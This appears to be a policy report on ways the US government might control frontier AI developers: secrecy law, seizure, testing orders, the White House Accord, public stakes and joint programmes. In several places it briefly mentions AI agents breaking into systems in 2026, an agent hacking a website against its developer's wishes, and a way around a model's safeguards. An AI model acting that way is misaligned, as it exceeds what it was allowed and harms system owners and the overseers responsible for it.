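The government could control most frontier development without owning the companies involved. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this.

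The closest precedent for the secrecy stage is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about how to design nuclear weapons and produce their materials secret from the moment anyone created it, even a private researcher with no government funding. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge used the rule, by then part of a revised act, to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

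The act could apply to a model that produces secret details of bomb design, but not to AI methods in general. Congress would need a new law to cover those, and it would be harder to enforce than the original act. In 1946 a few government projects held most of what was known about atomic weapons. But AI researchers have published much of what is known in their field, and thousands of people in many countries know how to train a language model.

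The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers all technologies, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the Pentagon or another security agency considers an invention dangerous to publish, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An AI developer can avoid the law by not seeking a patent, and companies keep many training methods as trade secrets.

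A president also could not seize a developer such as OpenAI just by declaring that national security required it, because of the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Court ruled against him by 6 to 3 because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's reasoning in the case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

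Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution would require "just compensation", usually the market value of the property. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property, so the compensation requirement would probably cover model weights too. If the market valued a developer at $1 trillion, buying it would cost roughly as much as a year of American defence spending. If Ackerman is right that AI is a bubble, the government would pay an inflated price.

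Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would therefore fail in court unless judges abandoned a very old rule. The Defense Production Act would not help him either, because it lets the government place orders but not take ownership. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property, with payment, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

A government that wanted control of AI companies would have a strong financial reason not to buy them. It could pay less by taking control temporarily. In December 1917, during the First World War, President Wilson took over the railways under a law that Congress had passed the year before. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their previous earnings, and they got their railways back in 1920. Regulation would cost less still, since courts rarely require compensation for rules that merely reduce a company's value.

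### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner presents the government project mainly as a prediction. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. That period has not ended, so the forecast could still come true.

His technical forecasts have been fairly accurate. He predicted that AI would outperform people with doctorates in raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reported that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten such experts on advanced science questions, which is a narrower achievement. He also predicted frightening demonstrations, possibly including AI that hacked critical systems on its own, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came close to that.

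The political response has been weaker than Aschenbrenner expected. Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies and his interest in buying shares in them fall far short of a national project. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It brings together the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data for scientific research, but does not put frontier developers under government direction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also went against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the government excluded a leading developer rather than bringing it into a national project. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, a 2026 piece in the newsletter Faster, Please, still treats his proposed consortium as hypothetical and expresses doubt that it will happen even if the technology advances as predicted.

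The forecast is also vague enough that supporters could too easily claim it had come true. Aschenbrenner would count a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing as fulfilling it, and several AI companies already have large defence contracts. A fairer test is whether the leading developers have merged, their core researchers work at a government-secured site, and officials decide what the developers train next. As far as is publicly known, none of this had happened by early December 2026.

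## The case for private companies with the state as customer and overseer

The leading American developers are still private, and the Trump administration oversees them mostly by asking for their cooperation. People who favour this arrangement think the state can get what it needs from AI without directing the work. They argue that competing companies explore more approaches than one project would, and that AI is a general input like electricity rather than a single weapon. If so, a country gains most by using AI widely, and a secret programme would hinder that and reduce public trust.

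### The argument for private development

Nobody knows in advance which research method will produce the best AI. Suppose five companies each try a different method, and each method has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 67%, compared with 20% for a project that tries only one. Competition also helps when the inventor of a method is slow to use it. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

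The benefit shrinks when companies copy each other, and nearly all of them now build transformers. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) complain that private investment is heavily concentrated in generative AI and want the government to pay for alternatives. Chessen works at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. A state project can also try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project pursued a plutonium bomb and three ways of enriching uranium because its leaders did not know which would work.

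The comparison with electricity rests on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which many industries use, which keeps improving, and which leads its users to invent other things. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be one. They call it dangerous and misguided to imagine a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing.

An army can rely on a general-purpose technology without controlling how companies produce it. Manufacturers need electricity and steel to build a stealth bomber, but the US government keeps only the design and some of the later production steps secret. Similarly, Anthropic supplied the language model for Maven, while the government held the surveillance feeds and target records that made the model useful for planning strikes. A foreign army with the same model would not have that data.

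If AI is a general input, inventing it first matters less than using it well, a point Chessen and Martell take from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In Ding's account, Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the stronger economy because it trained far more ordinary engineers to use new machine tools across many industries. Similarly, American factories gained the most from electricity in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened, once their owners had rearranged the buildings around electric motors. Hospitals and small firms cannot start adapting their work to AI in this way if the government keeps the model secret.

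Chessen and Martell use nuclear power as an example of lost public trust. They count 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years, and say it still lost public support because people associated it with the bomb and feared radiation. Fear is only part of the explanation, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors because of high costs before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Private ownership does not guarantee trust either, especially after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

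Chessen and Martell propose a large public AI programme modelled on Apollo rather than leaving AI to the market. It would put federal money into education, energy, data and safety research. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. Their essay makes a strong case against secrecy and military control, but their programme would give the state a much bigger role than customer and overseer.

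### Where the comparison with electricity fails

A spy could steal a model's weights on a hard drive. In this respect the weights are less like a power station than like enriched uranium, which is very hard to make but much easier to use once made. A government that accepts the comparison between AI and electricity may therefore still have to guard the data centres.

The claim that a model is only a raw ingredient was also more convincing in 2024. Aschenbrenner noted that year that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in a test of real programming work, while an agent with extra software built around a model solved 14–23%. Models now need much less of this software, and Claude Mythos Preview has completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. A frontier model is getting close to a finished weapon for hacking, but an army still has to add hardware, data and trained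 people to use one for drones or supply planning.

Electricity did not always stay in private hands. France nationalised most of its electricity industry in 1946, and Britain followed in 1948. In the United States, the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority helped power the Manhattan Project's uranium plants. These governments mainly wanted cheap, reliable power and had little interest in keeping electricity secret. The comparison is therefore a good argument against Aschenbrenner, who wants state control because he sees AI as a weapon, but a weak one against Sitaraman and Pascal, who want to regulate AI companies like utilities and build a public alternative.

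### The Pentagon's technology chief on state ownership

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposed state ownership in a television interview on 16 September 2026. Asked whether the government should take stakes in the major AI companies, he replied "I hope not", according to BOL News. He did not want the government "in the middle" of companies that are now among the largest in the world. About two weeks later, President Trump said he was open to such stakes.

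Michael also opposed regulating AI before release, which he described as the European approach. He preferred letting companies develop their products and enforcing existing law when something went wrong. He doubted that any regulation would have prevented the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face, and suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks.

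Michael added that a small group of AI executives should not hold too much power. He had written the memo that the Pentagon used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so he plainly does not think that a customer must accept whatever terms a company offers. He wants the state to decide how it uses the product without owning the company that makes it.

### Government testing before release

Government testing of frontier models began in 2024 by agreement with the developers. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements, and the White House drafted an order to set up a more formal process. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that in May the White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony, then called it off about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned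 the president that morning. Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Trump signed the order on 2 June after all. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), but it allowed at most 30 days for government testing, down from 90 (GigaLaw, *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*).

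The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. The order specifies that this process does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

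heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the companies as "voluntold". The secrecy of the test is a more specific problem, because outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats competing developers alike. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want an early look at a model that is good at hacking. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model during testing, but leaves the details to be worked out with developers.

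Officials had 60 days, until about 1 August, to design the process, but they intervened in two releases before then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and took it offline within days. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access by foreign nationals, apparently because of a way around the model's safeguards. Such a letter uses export-control law, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence to supply a product to foreigners. Anthropic may have withdrawn the model for everyone because it is hard to check every user's nationality quickly.

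The second case was GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, and Sam Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would delay the full launch and start with a small group of partners. The government limited the group to about 20 and had to approve each one, which was stricter than OpenAI had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports. OpenAI argued in its launch post that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users.

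The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model release but did not order it to. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest model to an order, so it had good reason to agree. Fear cannot be the whole explanation, since Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source saying the company was already working with officials before Anthropic received its letter.

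John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called this "vibe policymaking". In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he complained that the United States had no reliable measure of frontier AI risk, no agreed process for acting on one, and no institution to do either. The June order was meant to supply a measure and a process, at least for cyber risks, but it did not create an institution with power to enforce them.

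### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to introduce internal controls that track what their models can do, set up teams to run the controls, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

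The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have a committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

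Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. But the law sets standards for those audits, and since the Enron scandal a separate body has inspected the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no comparable legal standard for a safe model, and a strict auditor might lose the client.

Trump calls the Accord morally binding. Breaking it could still have some legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has penalised companies for breaking their own privacy promises. It might treat a false claim about safety audits the same way, but that would not oblige a company to stay in the Accord.

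On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael are among the vice chairs, and David Sacks takes part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times. The Force will examine risks to banks, energy, transport and water, as well as the possible harm from too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

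Clayton has sounded firmer than Michael. He said in October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by authority from Congress.

Existing law may not fit Clayton's example well. The main federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, so it may not cover a developer whose agent hacks a website against the developer's wishes. The victim could still sue. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, and The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that it will concentrate on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

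### What the government can compel

| Measure | What it involves | What the government can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | Up to 30 days of early access | Nothing |
| Request over GPT-5.6 | A launch limited to selected partners | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nothing directly |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice to the president | Nothing, though it can recommend new laws |
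| Export-control letter | A licence before foreigners can use a model | Compliance, with penalties for a breach |
| Existing criminal and civil law | Prosecutions and lawsuits | Punishment or compensation, usually after the harm |

The main objection to the American arrangement is that a company can stop cooperating when cooperation hurts its business, which is when the government needs it most. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a developer that submits to testing will release its model later than one that does not. A developer in a close race therefore has a reason to refuse, or to hand over the model late. Long reviews would also strain the testers. Developers released six models in one recent three-month period, so the government would have had about six models to test at any time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews.

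Defenders can answer that the government has plenty of leverage without owning the companies. It is a large customer, it controls exports, and it can exclude a supplier from military contracts. OpenAI gave way when it was only asked. But these powers were designed for other purposes and cover frontier development unevenly. An export-control letter can cut off foreign users, but it would not normally stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it inside its American offices. Officials can also use these powers suddenly and in private, which makes it hard for a company to know what officials expect.

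Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted a formal voluntary process partly for that reason. They warned that without one, the government would get access through private deals, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". Rozenshtein has since taken a job at Anthropic, according to Lawfare, but the two wrote their warning before the government's interventions in June, which confirmed it.

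Another reply is that the state should prepare to act without yet taking control. The legal think tank LawAI calls this "radical optionality". It wants governments to adopt measures that keep their options open and improve safety without slowing innovation much. Compulsory incident reports would probably qualify, since a company that already investigates its failures could send the results to the government with little extra work. The United States tried something similar in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

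Oversight can be mandatory even when development is private. Boeing designs and builds airliners as a private company, but airlines cannot carry passengers in a new model until the government has certified it. Congress could similarly require government tests of frontier models and leave the companies to decide what to build. That would answer much of the objection about leverage, but it could slow American AI development, a concern that Sacks reportedly raised before Trump cancelled the signing in May.

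## The case for shared ownership and joint programmes

Mandatory testing could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the companies would still own the technology and keep the profits. Some proposals would give the public part of the developers' stock. Others would have companies and one or more governments run a programme together. Under full nationalisation, the state would own, direct and fund development, whereas these plans divide those roles. The proposals also differ in who, if anyone, could stop a training run.

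### What 5% of OpenAI would buy

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks to give the Trump administration 5% of the company. Ziady (2026) writes in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that other American AI companies would hand over similar stakes, to be held by a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and helps to pay residents a yearly dividend. A deal might need an act of Congress.

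OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth $70 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 or $206 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get $6 to $10 a year. Alaska can pay $1,000 because its fund holds more than $89 billion for about 740,000 people.

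The stake would give the government very little control without a seat on the board. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, but directors and managers decide what to train and when to release it. A shareholder with 5% can change the result only of a close vote. At OpenAI it might not be able to do even that, because under the structure adopted in 2025 a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. The government could probably influence OpenAI's training more through conditions in a large contract.

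President Trump had raised the idea of public stakes a month earlier, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He said the public would become a "partner" in the companies. His officials disagreed on how to hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state fund, according to the AFP report in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Under Bessent's plan, $70 billion would give each of the country's 73 million children about $960, and the government would get no votes.

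Anthropic announced its own version in October. It would put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit fund", and the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic would own the fund, so the public would get money but no say over the company. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share, then worth about $146, to "every kid in America".

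### Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Associated Press that a 5% stake is a way to "buy off the public" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). In June he introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company through a one-time tax paid in stock. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

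A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, gives the members five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals can conflict, for example when a delay for safety causes a company to lose its lead.

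With half the votes, the commission could block a merger and would have a lot of influence over who sits on the board, but it would have no direct power over a training run. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's first outline included board representation. The bill's summary, however, mentions only voting shares. To stop a run that the directors supported, the commission might have to replace them first. Leading models train for a little over 100 days, so the run could finish before the next annual meeting.

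Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to every American. An annual payout of 5% would be enough, since it would provide $350 billion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders admitted that many of the companies make no profit.

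He also claims that the government would lose nothing if AI stocks collapsed. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and the government owes compensation for a seizure but not for a tax. The owners would surely argue in court that taking half a company is a seizure whatever Congress calls it. AFP gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

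### What the Intel stake shows about control

The Trump administration's 9.9% stake in Intel is the obvious precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each. It used $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. The stake's value later rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But the government lost about $10 billion on the General Motors shares it bought when it rescued the company after the 2008 financial crisis, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

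Trump announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10%" of Intel, according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. Intel called the holding "passive ownership", with no board seat and no special right to information. The terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, support the company's description. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions such as proposals that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

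The deal may even have reduced the government's influence. The government received shares it can hardly vote, and in return it released Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant agreement, which had set conditions on how Intel used public money. The government also gave up its right to reclaim part of an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits.

The government did get leverage over one decision. For five years after the deal closed, it may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At the share price implied by the $41 billion figure, about $95, that right would be worth roughly $18 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep the foundries during those five years, even though the government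 cannot order it to.

A stake in an AI developer could work the same way, with a penalty if the company moved its model weights abroad. The government could also ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. The government already holds one in U.S. Steel. A golden share with a veto over dangerous training runs would give the state more control over safety than 5% of OpenAI's ordinary stock.

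### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

In a joint programme, the government works with AI companies towards a shared goal and need not own any of them. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, takes as his model Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he proposes that the government define a goal and tests for it, pay for a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power, and protect the companies from spies. His goal is an AI system that does research and could make ten years of progress in one.

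Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates based on three different technologies. It mainly worked by removing financial risk for companies. The government paid them to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and promised to buy those doses. Moderna also received money for development, while Pfizer accepted only an order worth $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Estimates of the programme's cost by early 2021 range from about $12 billion to $18 billion. The programme missed its original target of 300 million doses by January 2021, as companies had released only about 64 million by then.

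AI companies need this kind of help less. Drug companies hesitate to build factories for a vaccine that may fail, but investors gave Anthropic $65 billion in one recent funding round, several times the cost of Warp Speed. Public money would do more in areas that investors neglect, such as protection from foreign spies. Laye's goal is also harder to test than a vaccine, because researchers can count infections in a trial but have no agreed way to measure ten years of progress in AI. He is "certain" that the right coordination would achieve this goal in a year, but he offers no evidence.

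Laye also leaves out the independent oversight that made Warp Speed safer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the programme's managers, decided whether to authorise a vaccine, and independent boards watched the trials for harm. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks after a participant in Britain fell ill. A Warp Speed for AI would need a similar independent body with the power to halt a training run, especially if the aim is AI that speeds up its own development.

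### A partnership between the United States and its allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The last step would be agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by one country or by big technology companies, but admits that building such institutions could take decades.

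Each country's regulator would be able to stop a training run. Developers would first report planned runs and assess their risks, and might eventually need permission to start. An international agency would check the national regulators, and countries that failed its checks could not import the most advanced chips. The import ban might work because so few companies make these chips. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear exports.

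The plan depends on training becoming so expensive that even large companies want partners. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible in 2030 would use about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He added that the case would be much weaker if developers found cheaper methods. The case has weakened a little because private investors have supplied far more money than seemed likely in 2024.

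Allies would have to trust the United States to keep sharing. Turkey was one of eight partner countries that helped to pay for developing the F-35 fighter. Turkish companies made parts for the jet, and Turkey planned to buy about 100, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. An ally that closed its own AI projects to join Belfield's partnership would have little AI capability of its own to rely on after a similar dispute.

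### Shares for the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States. One country might hold up to 20%, for example. Bostrom expects that rivals who share in the profits would have less reason to race, and that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company against seizure.

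The host government could still block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Sanders's tax would break such a promise. Congress can repeal its promises, so Bostrom would also place some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments. Each extra site would also need guarding against theft.

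Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is fairer than an American national project. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project that they owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, which is slightly more equal.

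The comparison works better for money than for power. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000, so founders who held 1% of the shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But founders often insist on extra votes, which could let a few people run his company even if it had millions of owners.

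Bostrom points out that the existing system resembles his model. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, and Anthropic has since gone public. A large Chinese stake would be much harder, because the American government can block foreign investments that threaten national security.

### Karp's union of state and software

Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, cares more about what engineers work on than about who owns the companies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that American scientists and the state built the country's power together in the mid-20th century, and that Silicon Valley then turned to advertising, shopping and entertainment. They think deterrence will increasingly depend on software, and that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide. So in their view, engineers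 owe their help to the country that made their success possible. They cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as one example of the industry failing in this duty.

Under this arrangement the companies would remain private, the government would specify and pay for what it needs, and engineers would not refuse lawful military work because they disliked a policy. The history supports part of the argument, but in the 1960s the government also paid for most American research and development, which gave it far more influence over companies than an appeal to duty would. Karp asks engineers to serve the state again without saying how the state would regain that influence.

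His advice would also be profitable for Palantir, the Pentagon's main contractor for Maven. He may still be right, and Palantir was seeking military work when many technology companies avoided it, but governments should be careful when a supplier recommends a closer union with industry.

| Proposal | Who would own the developers? | Who would direct the work? | Who would pay? | Who could stop a training run? |
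|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% plan | Investors, with 5% in a public fund | The companies | Shareholders, by giving up stock | The companies |
| Sanders's bill | Investors and a public fund, half each | The companies, with the fund voting half the shares | Shareholders, by giving up stock | The companies; the fund only through the board |
| Warp Speed for AI | Investors | The government sets goals, companies choose methods | Investors and taxpayers | The companies, unless Congress creates a regulator |
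| Allied partnership | The partners | A project led by the United States | Allied governments and companies | National regulators |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The companies | Private and state investors | The host government or the companies |
| Karp's union | Investors | The government sets needs, companies build | The government, as customer | The companies |

### When the regulator is also an owner

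Any plan that gives the state a share of the profits also gives it a reason to treat the companies leniently. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, DeHaven also points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Some companies may see this leniency as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation.

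A larger public stake exposes the government to a larger loss if regulation lowers the company's value. If a strict safety rule reduced the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose $7 billion and a 50% stake would lose $70 billion.

There is some evidence that governments enforce rules less strictly against bodies they own. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public facilities in America broke two environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. But those facilities were fully public bodies, such as city water utilities, so a small passive stake probably has a weaker effect.

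General Motors shows how hard it is to prove such an effect in a single case. In 2010, when the government owned much of the company, federal safety officials decided not to investigate a faulty ignition switch that the company later linked to 124 deaths. But they had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of the company.

Defenders of public stakes can reply that the government already profits from AI companies through taxes. The federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would give the government a claim on about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, adding little to its existing interest. A 50% stake would give it a claim on almost 40 cents, nearly tripling that interest. But a stake, unlike a tax on every profitable company, gives the government a reason to favour particular companies. OpenAI's proposal would reduce that problem among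 the leading developers by taking the same share of each, though the government might still protect them from newcomers.

A separate fund could also separate the people who manage the shares from the people who write the rules. Norway's fund is the usual example, but it holds at most 10% of any listed company, and because it invests only outside Norway, it seldom owns companies that Norwegian officials regulate. An American AI fund would mostly own companies that the US government regulates.

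Sanders could answer that his fund is meant to restrain the companies as well as profit from them, which is fair if the commissioners put safety first. But the fund's popularity would depend on yearly payments to voters, and the commission would reduce those payments if it halted a profitable model.

Warp Speed is the most convincing evidence that a government can have a large interest in a product and still regulate it strictly, if a separate agency has clear legal powers and officials willing to use them. The government had spent billions on the vaccines and the White House wanted them quickly, but in October 2020 the FDA insisted on about two months of follow-up data from the trials, over White House objections. This ruled out authorisation before the presidential election. The United States has no such agency for frontier AI, and the White House Accord relies on auditors whom the companies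 choose.

The administration has been buying stakes without first putting such protections in place. The government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato count cited by CBS News, and DeHaven says Congress did not approve the strategy. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. His financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Democrats in Congress have asked what would stop the government's holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027.

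## Could a government build frontier AI itself?

The Trump administration's stakes in 41 companies leave all the technical work to those companies. A state-owned AI developer would instead have to buy computing power on the scale of the industry leaders and hire people who know how to train a frontier model. The United States could probably afford the computing power, though most of its allies could not do so alone. Hiring the people would be harder than buying the computing power. State technology programmes have also had a worse record than the usual comparison with the atomic bomb suggests.

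### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo would cost today

The fairest way to compare large programmes is by their share of national output, because the American economy has grown since the 1940s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* finds that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of US output in their most expensive year. If output in 2026 is about $32 trillion, the same share would be $128 billion. Apollo was only part of NASA's work, and *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's whole budget at about 0.8% of output at Apollo's peak.

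Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their October guidance was $720–740 billion and that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

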